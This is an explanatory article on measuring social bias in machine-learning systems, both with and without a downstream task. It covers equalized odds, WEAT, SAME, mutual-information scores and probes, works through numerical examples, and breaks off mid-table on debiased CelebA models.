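# Measuring bias with and without a downstream task: classifier-based and classifier-free fairness measures

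## What does it mean to measure bias with or without a downstream task?

A fairness measure is a number that describes how differently a machine-learning system treats or depicts groups of people, such as women and men. Researchers can measure bias in a finished system, for example by comparing a job-screening model's decisions for women with its decisions for men. Many systems first turn each input into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and researchers can also look for bias in those vectors before anyone has decided what to use them for. The same vectors may feed dozens of products, so one audit of the vectors might cover all of them. However, people are affected by what a product decides or displays, which an audit of the vectors doesn't measure directly.

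### One encoder, several users

Suppose one company trains a text encoder and several others use it. A recruiting firm feeds it applicants' biographies, a newspaper feeds it reader comments, and an insurer feeds it claim letters. The encoder $f$ turns each input $x$ into a vector $r = f(x)$, which researchers call the representation or embedding. The recruiting firm then trains a classifier $h$, called the head, on these vectors. The head's output $\hat{y} = h(r)$ is the prediction, which is either to invite the applicant or not.

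$$x \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{encoder } f\ }\; r \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{head } h\ }\; \hat{y}$$

Screening applicants is the firm's downstream task. To train the head, the firm needs past cases with a known task label $y$, which here is whether the applicant was actually qualified. The newspaper has a different task, with its own labels and head, but its vectors come from the same $f$. The protected attribute $z$ is a person's membership in one of the groups we want to compare, such as sex or race. The encoder need not receive $z$ as an input.

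The same chain applies beyond text. Li and Abd-Almageed (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Assessment Of Learned Representations Of Pretrained Face Recognition*, set it out for faces, where $x$ is a photograph, $y$ is the person's identity and $z$ is their sex. The recruiting case is also realistic. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 online biographies and trained classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations each person had from the text after the opening sentence. In one version, $r$ was the average of the biography's word vectors and $h$ was a logistic regression. They used the gender implied by the pronouns as $z$.

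### Three ways to compare decisions

Say 100 women and 100 men apply to the recruiting firm, and 40 of the women and 60 of the men are qualified. The head accepts 24 qualified women and 48 qualified men. It also accepts 6 unqualified women and 4 unqualified men.

The demographic parity gap is the difference in the rate of positive decisions:

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=\text{man}) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=\text{woman}) = \tfrac{52}{100} - \tfrac{30}{100} = 0.22$$

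The true-positive-rate gap makes the same comparison among qualified people only:

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, z=\text{man}) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, z=\text{woman}) = \tfrac{48}{60} - \tfrac{24}{40} = 0.20$$

Equalized odds is a condition, and a head either meets it or fails it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined it as independence of the prediction and the protected attribute once one knows the true label:

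$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y, z=\text{man}) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y, z=\text{woman}) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

In the example, the false-positive rates match (4/40 and 6/60 are both 0.10), but the true-positive rates are 0.80 and 0.60, so the head fails equalized odds. Hardt and his co-authors also proposed equal opportunity, a weaker condition that requires only the true-positive rates to match.

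They had two complaints about demographic parity, and the same applicants illustrate both. A head that made no errors would accept all 40 qualified women and all 60 qualified men. Its true-positive-rate gap would be zero, but its demographic parity gap would be 0.20, so a rule requiring equal acceptance rates would forbid it. If the firm instead accepted 40 qualified men and 40 women picked at random, about 16 of those women would be qualified. The demographic parity gap would be zero, but a qualified man would have a 0.67 chance of acceptance and a qualified woman a 0.40 chance. Too little training data on women would be enough to cause this, without any malice.

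De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that a true-positive-rate gap can also make an existing imbalance worse. In an occupation with 20 women and 80 men, the same rates of 0.60 and 0.80 mean that the head correctly classifies 12 women and 64 men. Women therefore drop from 20% of the occupation to about 16% of the people a recruiter would find. In their dataset of biographies, with names and pronouns left in, the gap had a correlation of 0.86 with women's share of each occupation when the classifier used averaged word vectors.

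*Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) found 26 fairness measures in the literature on language systems. It showed that 22 of them are built the same way, by choosing a score to compute for each group and then a way to compare the scores.

### "Classifier-free" covers two different questions

Dividing fairness measures into "classifier-based" and "classifier-free" conflates two questions: whether someone has to choose a downstream task before computing the measure, and whether computing it involves training a predictor. The answers can differ, so there are four possible combinations.

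| | Involves training a predictor | Involves no training |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs a downstream task** | True-positive-rate gap of a hiring model | Forced-choice hiring questions to a finished language model |
| **Needs no downstream task** | Probe | Association score |

The hiring model needs a task to define $y$ and a head to produce $\hat{y}$. A probe is also a classifier, but a researcher trains it to predict $z$ from $r$ only to measure how much information about the group the vectors contain. The researcher can do this without knowing whether a recruiter or a newspaper will use the vectors.

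An association score also requires no training. It measures how much closer one group's vectors are to a set of concepts than another group's are. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, describe the standard example, in which male words are closer to words about careers and female words are closer to words about family.

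The top-right cell would have looked odd before language models could answer questions directly. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, gave leading models pairs of equally good candidates and had them pick one, with no neutral option. In the version about social class, the models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. This is a hiring task, but the auditors neither trained a head nor examined representations, so neither "classifier-based" nor "classifier-free" describes it well.

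Some measures are hard to classify. Li and Abd-Almageed score a representation $r$ by its mutual information with the protected attribute $z$ (how much knowing $r$ reduces uncertainty about $z$), as a fraction of its maximum possible value. To estimate this, they train a neural network to distinguish genuine pairs of $r$ and $z$ from mismatched ones, rather than to predict anyone's sex or race. The score is classifier-free if that means it doesn't use predictions of $z$, but it should be grouped with probes if any measure that requires training a model counts as classifier-based.

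The same authors sorted the measures in use into four families. The last two columns here apply the grid's questions to each family, with the second question reworded to settle the border case.

| Family | Examples | Needs a task? | Reads a classifier's output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy across groups | Spread of accuracy between groups | Yes | Yes |
| Leakage into predictions | Demographic parity, equalized odds | Yes | Yes |
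| Estimated correlation | Accuracy or loss of a probe | No | Yes |
| Statistical dependence | Distance correlation, mutual information | No | No |

Li and Abd-Almageed separated the bottom row from the rest, which they grouped as measures that depend on a predictor's output. They distrusted probes in particular because, they argued, a small network can find correlations in data that has none. Dividing the measures by whether they need a downstream task would put the line one row higher and group probes with the bottom row. An argument that "classifier-free" measures are better may therefore be an argument against probes and have little to do with downstream tasks. The four families also leave out association scores, probably because Li and Abd-Almageed were working on faces, where there are no word lists to compare.

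### Intrinsic and extrinsic

Language researchers draw nearly the same distinction, calling a measure intrinsic if it applies to the model in isolation and extrinsic if it applies to a downstream task. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025) defines intrinsic bias as bias that a model's representations encode independently of any application, and extrinsic bias as biased behaviour in downstream tasks. *From Global to Local* (2025) uses the terms "pre-training bias" and "downstream bias" for CLIP, an encoder that handles images and text together.

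Some bias tests involve no downstream task but still measure a model's output rather than its vectors. One of the intrinsic tests that Arzaghi and colleagues use is the question "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. The score is the gap between the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words. The test is task-free because no one is making a decision about a loan. Researchers disagree about how to classify such tests. Arzaghi and colleagues count BBQ, a well-known set of questions about stereotypes, among their intrinsic benchmarks, while Guey and colleagues count it among their ten extrinsic tools.

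Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, distinguish where a bias resides from how it is measured. In their view, researchers can study intrinsic bias in the model, by examining its vectors, or in the model's output, by using careful prompting as a proxy for the vectors. They treat both questions as separate from the distinction between implicit and explicit bias, which concerns how openly a bias shows.

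### Who has to choose

The company that makes an encoder usually cannot compute a true-positive-rate gap, because the product that will use the encoder does not exist yet. Bommasani, Khani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, call large pretrained models intermediary assets "with no specified purpose before they are adapted". The company has $x$ and $r$, and perhaps $z$ for a sample of people, but it does not have $y$ or $\hat{y}$. It can invent a task and test the encoder on that, but the result then depends on the task it chose.

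Work on fair representations has built this ignorance into its models of who prepares data and who uses it. In *Provably Fair Representations* (2017), a data producer prepares the representation without seeing the labels that a data user will train on. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) describes an owner who sells representations to vendors, some of whom only want useful predictions while others try to discriminate. The owner simulates a discriminating vendor during training, on the assumption that an indifferent vendor will not do worse than one who is trying to discriminate. If the simulated vendor is too weak, the owner will underestimate what a real one could do. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) identifies a similar limitation in earlier methods, whose guarantees held only for users specified in advance. In *Back to the Drawing Board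 for Fair Representation Learning* (2024), the parties all belong to one company, where the leadership sets the fairness criterion, one team produces the representation and other teams use it.

The recruiting firm is in the opposite position. It knows the task and holds the predictions, which is almost enough to compute the gaps defined above. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious, meaning that they depend only on the joint distribution of label, prediction and protected attribute. An auditor can therefore compute them without knowing anything about the encoder. But Hardt and colleagues also proved that two situations most people would judge differently can produce identical joint distributions, in which case no oblivious test can distinguish them.

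The firm often cannot inspect the encoder. If it buys vectors and trains its own head, it can at least run a probe on the vectors, but it cannot do this if it buys only finished answers. Guey and colleagues accessed all their models through one paid gateway and left intrinsic benchmarks out of their comparison, partly because those benchmarks need access to embeddings. Abramski and colleagues report the same obstacle for large language models in general.

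### Unequal shares and demeaning portrayals

The two kinds of measure also tend to capture different harms. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, use the already common distinction between allocational and representational harms. An allocational (or allocative) harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly. A representational harm arises when a system depicts some groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. Arzaghi and colleagues link representational harm to intrinsic bias, which can reinforce stereotypes, and allocational harm to extrinsic bias, which can lead to unequal treatment in decisions.

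Downstream tasks can cause representational harms as well as allocational ones, so pairing them with allocation alone is only a reasonable first guess. Bommasani and colleagues list search engines that return sexualised pictures of Black women and translation systems that default to male pronouns among the harms of finished applications. Both harms are representational, and both show up only in a product. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2022) identifies four types of representational harm that image-tagging systems can cause, and image tagging is a downstream task. Blodgett and colleagues also classify differences in system performance between groups as representational harm, so under their scheme a gap in accuracy need not involve allocation.

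Measuring bias without a downstream task also has a limitation. Bommasani and colleagues describe the biases inside a pretrained model as latent, meaning that one can measure them directly but they cause harm only once somebody adapts the model and applies it. For example, stereotyped associations among a model's vectors demean no one until a product displays them. An association score is therefore evidence of a risk, and the size of that risk depends on what people build.

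Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language systems, and 54 of them dealt with embeddings, more than with any other topic. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to be motivated by downstream effects, typically on résumé filtering, that they did not measure. Of the 146 papers, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, and four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it.

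## How is bias scored from the geometry of a representation?

Text encoders tend to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. If the vector for "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man", the encoder probably learned from text that linked nursing with women. Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

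$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known association score is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people pair concepts as fast as they can and a faster pairing counts as a stronger association. WEAT uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time.

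The test needs four lists of words: two sets of targets, $X$ and $Y$, and two sets of attributes, $A$ and $B$. Here the targets are jobs and the attributes are male and female words. For each target word $w$, one takes its average similarity to the words in $A$ and subtracts its average similarity to the words in $B$:

$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)$$

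The effect size $d$ is the difference between the two target sets' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

Suppose an encoder produces two-dimensional vectors, with "he" at (1, 0), "man" at (0.8, 0.6), "she" at (0, 1) and "woman" at (0.6, 0.8). Four jobs have these invented vectors:

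| Job | Vector | he | man | she | woman | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| carpenter | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.96 | 0.60 | −0.28 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| nurse | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.94 | −0.41 |
| hairdresser | (−0.28, 0.96) | −0.28 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.60 | −0.74 |

"Engineer" has an average similarity of 0.95 to the male words and 0.54 to the female words, so its score is the difference, 0.41. The scores of the first two jobs average 0.58, and those of the other two average −0.58. The difference between these averages is 1.15 and the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.60, so $d$ is 1.92, out of a maximum of 2.

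*The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) points out that a large effect size can also arise by chance from how the vectors are spread out in the space. To check for this, Caliskan and her co-authors added a permutation test. It divides the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. Eight words on each side allow 12,870 divisions, but the four jobs here allow only six, so the $p$-value cannot go below 1/6, however strong the association is.

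Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe, a public set of word vectors, trained here on 840 billion words of web text. They took their word lists from psychology studies and replicated every human association they tested. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words (effect size $d$ = 1.50), and European American names were closer than African American names to pleasant words (1.41). Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words (1.81). The effect size for people who took the career test was 0.72. The human figure depends on variation in people's reaction times and the GloVe figure on variation between words, so the difference doesn't mean that web text is more biased than people are.

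### From words to sentences and images

GloVe has one vector for each word, but later encoders give a word a different vector in each sentence, or produce one vector for the whole sentence. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test, which puts each test word into a plain template such as "This is a nurse" and applies the WEAT formula to the sentence vectors. The method assumes that the template adds no meaning. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* that the test gave rather inconsistent results.

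Other researchers average a word's vectors over many real sentences. However, *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) argues that a language encoder like BERT has no single bias value. It will show different gender associations when it processes a newspaper than when it processes a misogynistic forum.

In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) replaced the words with sets of photographs. An image search for "pleasantness" returned mostly cartoons and pictures of the word itself, so they represented abstract concepts with concrete examples, such as a sunset for "pleasant" and a morgue for "unpleasant".

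Steed and Caliskan tested two encoders, iGPT and SimCLRv2, trained on 1.2 million unlabeled web images. Of 15 associations known from tests on people, 8 were significant in at least one encoder. Both encoders associated men with careers and women with family, with effect sizes of 0.62 and 0.74. But iGPT associated lighter skin with pleasantness (1.26) and SimCLRv2 did not (−0.19). Steed and Caliskan attribute the seven non-significant associations to small samples, often fewer than ten images per group, and warn that a non-significant result doesn't show an absence of bias. They also ran 1,000 tests on randomly shuffled images, and 1.2% were significant at the 1% level, about as many as expected by chance.

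Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, in *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning visual models*, compared 11 image encoders that had the same architecture and training images but different training tasks. One encoder, trained to recognise how far a picture had been rotated, showed no significant bias at the 1% level in 39 tests. Contrastive encoders, which learn to give similar vectors to altered copies of one picture, showed 8 to 12 significant biases. Chance would produce about 0.4. Since every encoder was tested on the same images, the difference must come from the encoders. The count also varied between layers of the same network, so an auditor's choice of layer affects the result.

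### What can distort the score

Someone has to choose the words used to compute these scores. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) argues that an expert in the United States might not think to test for caste, and would then miss biases against certain Indian surnames. It proposes generating the tests automatically. The choice of words can also change the score within a single topic. When Schröder and her co-authors recomputed several scores from random halves of a list of occupations, WEAT moved by about 4% of its range on average and the other scores by roughly 0.1% to 0.2%.

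Word frequency limits the lists further. Some of the African American names in the original psychology study were too rare in GloVe's training text, so Caliskan and her colleagues dropped them, along with an equal number of European American names picked at random. The result therefore applies only to names that are fairly common on the web.

The effect size is also only relative. In the test on age, young people's names were closer than old people's names to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.21, but both sets of names were closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. The effect size therefore doesn't show that GloVe associates old people's names with unpleasantness.

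The most serious problem for an auditor is that effect sizes from different encoders are not comparable. Suppose a second encoder has the same associations as the invented one above, but each is a tenth as strong. The difference between the job sets and the standard deviation both shrink to a tenth, so $d$ is still 1.92. Suppose a third encoder matches the second, except that every job's association is shifted by 0.2 towards the male words. All four jobs are then closer to the male words than to the female words, but $d$ is still 1.92.

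Leaving out the division doesn't solve this, because the largest possible value of $s$ depends on the encoder. Schröder and her colleagues proved that this maximum equals the distance between the average male and average female vectors, with each word's vector scaled to length 1 before averaging. In the example, the maximum is 0.85. An encoder that places "he" and "she" closer together has a lower maximum.

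They also give an example from BERT in which replacing one job, "sociologist", with a more stereotyped one, "nurse", moves the effect size from 1.73 to −0.09. This cannot be right as they describe it, because $d$ cannot fall below about 1 if both male-stereotyped jobs score higher than both female-stereotyped ones. Their proofs do not rely on the example.

*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, but Schröder and colleagues found conditions in which it underestimates bias. Schröder and colleagues still accept a high, significant effect size as proof that a stereotype is present. They object to treating a low effect size as evidence that bias is absent, and to using WEAT to rank encoders or to check whether debiasing has worked.

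### SAME

Schröder's group set out two requirements for a better score. A score is "magnitude-comparable" if its highest and lowest possible values don't depend on the attribute words. It is "unbiased-trustworthy" if it shows no bias when, and only when, every target word is equally similar to every group. WEAT's effect size meets the first requirement, since it always ranges from −2 to 2, but fails the second because the biases of individual words can cancel out.

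Their own score, SAME (Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings), meets both. It takes the direction from the average female vector $\hat{b}$ to the average male vector $\hat{a}$, and measures how far each word in a set $W$ leans along that direction either way:

$$\text{SAME}(W) = \frac{1}{|W|} \sum_{w \in W} \left| \cos(w,\, \hat{a} - \hat{b}) \right|$$

SAME tells the three invented encoders apart:

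| Encoder | $s$ for the four jobs | WEAT $d$ | SAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41, 0.74, −0.41, −0.74 | 1.92 | 0.68 |
| Ten times weaker | 0.04, 0.07, −0.04, −0.07 | 1.92 | 0.07 |
| Weaker and shifted towards men | 0.24, 0.27, 0.16, 0.13 | 1.92 | 0.24 |

The table also shows that meeting the comparability requirement does not guarantee that a measure will distinguish between encoders. WEAT meets it but gives all three encoders the same score.

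SAME ignores signs, so it does not show which group a word leans towards. Two companion scores address this. "Skew" is the average lean of all the words, and "stereotype" is how much the lean varies between words.

To test the scores against a known bias, the researchers trained 330 versions of BERT on sentences in which they controlled how often each of 258 occupations went with a male or a female pronoun. They kept only the versions whose fill-in-the-blank answers matched that bias with an $R^2$ above 0.7. For individual occupations, SAME and WEAT's $s$ both reached an average $R^2$ of only about 0.4. The two are equal because they differ only by a constant factor within one encoder. SAME did better than WEAT over whole sets of occupations, but the researchers concluded that no cosine-based score fully captured what the models had learned. They recommended also testing a model on the task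 it will perform.

### Do the scores track employment?

Bommasani and Liang define bias as the distance between observed associations and reference associations, so bias is undefined until someone chooses a reference. Their framework, DivDist, measures how strongly a concept is associated with each group, rescales the strengths to sum to 1, and adds up the absolute differences from the reference. If "pilot" has an association of 0.3 with men and 0.2 with women, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. The bias is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 if the reference is an equal split, and zero if the reference is a workforce that is 60% male. The same steps work for more than two groups, and for text as well as vectors.

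They then tested their measures in eight ways adapted from the social sciences, where researchers routinely have to justify measures of things they cannot observe directly. Some tests are simple, such as checking whether "nurse" scores as female-leaning and whether results hold when the word lists change. When they cut the group word lists to three words, the new results had rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 with the originals.

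For predictive validity, they checked whether scores for 104 professions tracked the make-up of the US workforce. One comparison used word vectors from each decade of the twentieth century, and the other used modern vectors and 2010 census data. These are the rank correlations for gender:

| Score | By decade | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Simple cosine score | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Bommasani and Liang's score | 0.83 | 0.42 |
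| Direct Bias | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| MAC | −0.65 | 0.19 |

Direct Bias extracts a gender direction by principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most. The three scores that did well use averages instead. MAC (Mean Average Cosine Similarity) adds a word's associations with the groups when it should subtract them, so it doesn't measure a difference. Schröder and her colleagues also advise against both Direct Bias and MAC. In their BERT experiments, Direct Bias did worse when its direction was further from the average one.

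The results by decade are weaker evidence than they look, because there are only about ten decades and any two quantities that drift steadily over a century will correlate. In the 2010 comparison, which covers 104 professions, Bommasani and Liang's score ranked below both WEAT and the simple cosine score.

It is also unclear whether a score that tracks employment measures fairness. Caliskan and her colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the gender associations of 50 occupations in GloVe and the share of women in each occupation. Under Bommasani and Liang's definition, an encoder that mirrors the workforce perfectly is unbiased if the reference is the workforce, but biased if the reference is an equal split. The employment test therefore shows that a score picks up real associations, but not which of them are objectionable.

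### A score that trains a classifier

The Relative Negative Sentiment Bias score doesn't fit neatly on either side of the line between classifier-based and classifier-free measures. A researcher first trains a small classifier to tell positive words from negative ones by their vectors. The researcher then gives it words for different groups, such as religions or nationalities, and records how likely it considers each one to be negative. After rescaling these probabilities to shares $p_1, \dots, p_k$ that sum to 1, the score is their divergence from equal shares:

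$$\text{RNSB} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{1/k}$$

If three groups have negative probabilities of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, their shares are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the score is about 0.07. Doubling all three probabilities would not change the score.

Researchers count this score as intrinsic because the classifier is used only to measure the vectors. Like a probe, the score is task-free but classifier-based, although its classifier predicts sentiment rather than the group. If a company used the same classifier to sort customer reviews, that would be a downstream task.

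### From association to treatment

In one field experiment, economists answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. Caliskan and her colleagues tested the same names in GloVe and found that the European American ones were closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. Their first draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), treated closeness to pleasant words as a stand-in for an interview invitation. But the economists had measured how employers treated applicants, and the GloVe test involved no hiring decisions.

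A model's vectors can also contain an association that doesn't appear in its output. Bommasani and Liang found stronger gender associations in the vectors of GPT-2, an early language model, than in its training text, but much of the increase was absent from 250,000 passages GPT-2 wrote. They measured the vectors with a classifier and the text by counting words, so the different methods may explain part of the difference. They also warn that such an association could still appear in the output once someone trains the model for a particular task.

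## How is the amount of group information in a representation measured?

Group information is how much someone who sees the vector $r$ can learn about the protected attribute $z$. It covers every pattern in the representation that reveals $z$, whereas an association score detects only a pattern that a researcher chose in advance. For example, a combination of coordinates can reveal a person's sex even if no word list would pick it up. Measuring group information requires a group label for each person, but no concept words.

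### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty. If $P(z)$ is the share of people in group $z$, the entropy of the protected attribute is

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z P(z) \ln P(z)$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Two groups of equal size have an entropy of $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, the maximum for two groups. A 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.325 nats, lower because always guessing the larger group is right 90% of the time.

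Mutual information is the average drop in this uncertainty once someone sees the representation:

$$I(R;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{p(r,z)}{p(r)\,p(z)}\right]$$

The right-hand expression compares how often a vector and a group occur together to how often they would if they were unrelated. It is zero exactly when the representation and the group are independent.

Suppose an encoder represents each of 100 men and 100 women by a single digit, which is 1 for 80 of the men and 20 of the women and 0 for everyone else. Before the digit is seen, the uncertainty about a person's sex, or entropy, is 0.693 nats. Seeing the digit makes one sex 80% likely, which lowers the entropy to 0.500 nats. The mutual information between the digit and sex is the difference, 0.193 nats, or 28% of the original entropy.

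### Comparing the groups without probabilities

The formula needs the probability of every vector, which nobody knows when vectors have hundreds of coordinates. Distance correlation avoids this by using only the distances between people. For each pair of people $i$ and $j$, let $a_{ij}$ be the distance between their vectors, and let $b_{ij}$ be 0 if they belong to the same group and 1 if they don't. From each distance one subtracts the averages of its row and its column and adds back the overall average, which gives $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$. Then

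$$\text{dCor}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2 \, \sum_{i,j} B_{ij}^2}}$$

The result is high if people whose vectors are unusually far apart also tend to belong to different groups. Its maximum is 1, and in the full population it is 0 only if the vectors are independent of group membership.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two vectors are. If $m$ and $m'$ are the vectors of two randomly chosen men, and $w$ and $w'$ those of two randomly chosen women, then

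$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(m,m')] + \mathbb{E}[k(w,w')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(m,w)]$$

This is large when people resemble their own group more than the other one. If the kernel $k$ is the plain product $u \cdot v$, MMD compares only the two groups' average vectors. With a Gaussian kernel, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as two vectors move apart, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

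Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two groups give to any event. In the example, the digit is 1 for 80% of men and 20% of women, so the distance is 0.60. Here are all the measures for the same 200 people, with a kernel that is 1 for equal digits and 0 otherwise:

| Measure | Value | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.193 nats | 0.693 nats |
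| Mutual information divided by entropy | 0.28 | 1 |
| Squared distance correlation | 0.36 | 1 |
| Squared MMD | 0.72 | 2 |
| Total variation distance | 0.60 | 1 |

These measures are on different scales, so an auditor can't compare one encoder's distance correlation with another's mutual information. However, the measures often rise and fall together. MMD and total variation distance are both integral probability metrics, which take the largest difference between the groups' averages over some set of functions. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) used a metric of this kind to train representations that hide continuous attributes, such as age. As the training penalty increased, the mutual information between representation and attribute also fell.

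*Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) proposed a kernel measure that requires no training and compares how two models represent the same input. It can show which word vectors a debiasing method has changed, but it doesn't measure how much group information the vectors contain.

### Representation-level bias

Li and Abd-Almageed call a model fair at the level of the representation if $R$ and $Z$ are independent, an ideal that they consider unattainable in practice. Their score, representation-level bias, measures the distance from that ideal as a share of the maximum:

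$$B(R,Z) = \frac{I(R;Z)}{H(Z)}$$

The score ranges from 0, when the vectors reveal nothing about the group, to 1, when they reveal it completely. Dividing by the entropy makes results for two sexes, where entropy is at most 0.693 nats, comparable with results for four races, where it is at most 1.386 nats. The entropy formula in the paper omits the probability weights, but the reported values match the standard definition.

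To estimate the numerator, they used a method from Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, usually called MINE. It relies on a result by the mathematicians Donsker and Varadhan. For any function $T$ that assigns a number to a pair $(r,z)$,

$$I(R;Z) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{genuine pairs}}[T(r,z)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched pairs}}\left[e^{T(r,z)}\right]$$

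A genuine pair is a person's vector with that person's own group, and a mismatched pair combines a vector and a group drawn separately. The two sides are equal when $T$ is the logarithm of the ratio of a pair's frequency among genuine pairs to its frequency among mismatched pairs. In the example, this ratio is 1.6 for a man with a 1 and 0.4 for a woman with a 1, so the best $T$ gives them 0.47 and −0.92. The right-hand side is then 0.193, the true mutual information. If $T$ gives only half those values, it falls to 0.149.

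MINE uses a neural network for $T$ and trains it to maximize the right-hand side. At each step, the program draws a batch of genuine pairs, creates mismatched pairs by shuffling, computes the bound and adjusts the network's weights to raise it. Training stops when the bound no longer rises. Li and Abd-Almageed added a layer that first gives $r$ and $z$ the same number of dimensions, which made the estimates vary less over 50 random seeds.

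### What the score showed on digits and faces

They first tested the score on images of handwritten digits, in which each digit had its own typical colour. As the colours varied more within each digit, colour revealed less about the digit, and the score fell. Distance correlation did not fall when the variation was large. They then kept the test images fixed and changed only the training images. The score still fell as the training colours became more varied, so it reflected a difference between the trained networks.

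The results for faces were similar. The researchers used an image generator to build training sets with different proportions of women and men and tested every network on the same balanced set. Networks trained on more balanced training sets had lower scores.

#### Shuffled and mispaired data

Their main argument against probes comes from an experiment on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They measured how well a probe could tell a person's sex from a network's vectors, and then repeated this on data in which they had tried to destroy the connection:

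| Data | Probe's test accuracy | Probe's loss | Representation-level bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.7% | 0.054 | 0.874 |
| Features of each vector shuffled | 63.8% | 0.412 | 0.00002 |
| Vectors from other photographs | 99.9% | 0.000002 | 0.000003 |
| Sex labels shuffled | 92.3% | 0.179 | 0.00001 |
| Unrelated sex labels with the same entropy | 99.8% | 0.026 | 0.00001 |

Li and Abd-Almageed concluded that a probe finds correlations even when none exist, while their score does not. However, a probe cannot reach 99.9% accuracy on new examples if the data are truly mispaired. When the labels are unrelated to the vectors, the best strategy is to always guess the larger group. The entropy they report for sex in CelebA, 0.667 nats, corresponds to a split of about 61% to 39%, so the probe should have been right on about 61% of new examples.

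The probe had most likely memorised the pairs it was scored on, even though the paper calls the figure test accuracy. Alternatively, the mispairing may have left some connection between vectors and labels. The loss is also odd, because a probe that gets 0.1% of cases wrong has an average loss of at least 0.0007 across all cases under the usual definition, several hundred times the reported value. The accuracy and the loss probably come from different examples. The experiment is good evidence against scoring a probe on its own training data, but it doesn't show that a probe tested on new people would find correlations that aren't there.

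If the features had been shuffled into the same order for every photograph, the mutual information score should have stayed at 0.874, because that shuffle is reversible and mutual information doesn't change under a reversible transformation. The score instead fell to almost zero, which suggests that each vector got its own random order. That would also explain a probe accuracy close to 61%.

#### Debiased models

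They also compared a baseline network with four methods for reducing bias. The networks predicted visible attributes from CelebA photographs. Mean average precision measures how well a network ranks photographs with an attribute above those without it.

| Method | Precision, women | Precision, men | Squared distance correlation | Representation-level bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.8 | 72.2 | 0.697 | 0.954 |
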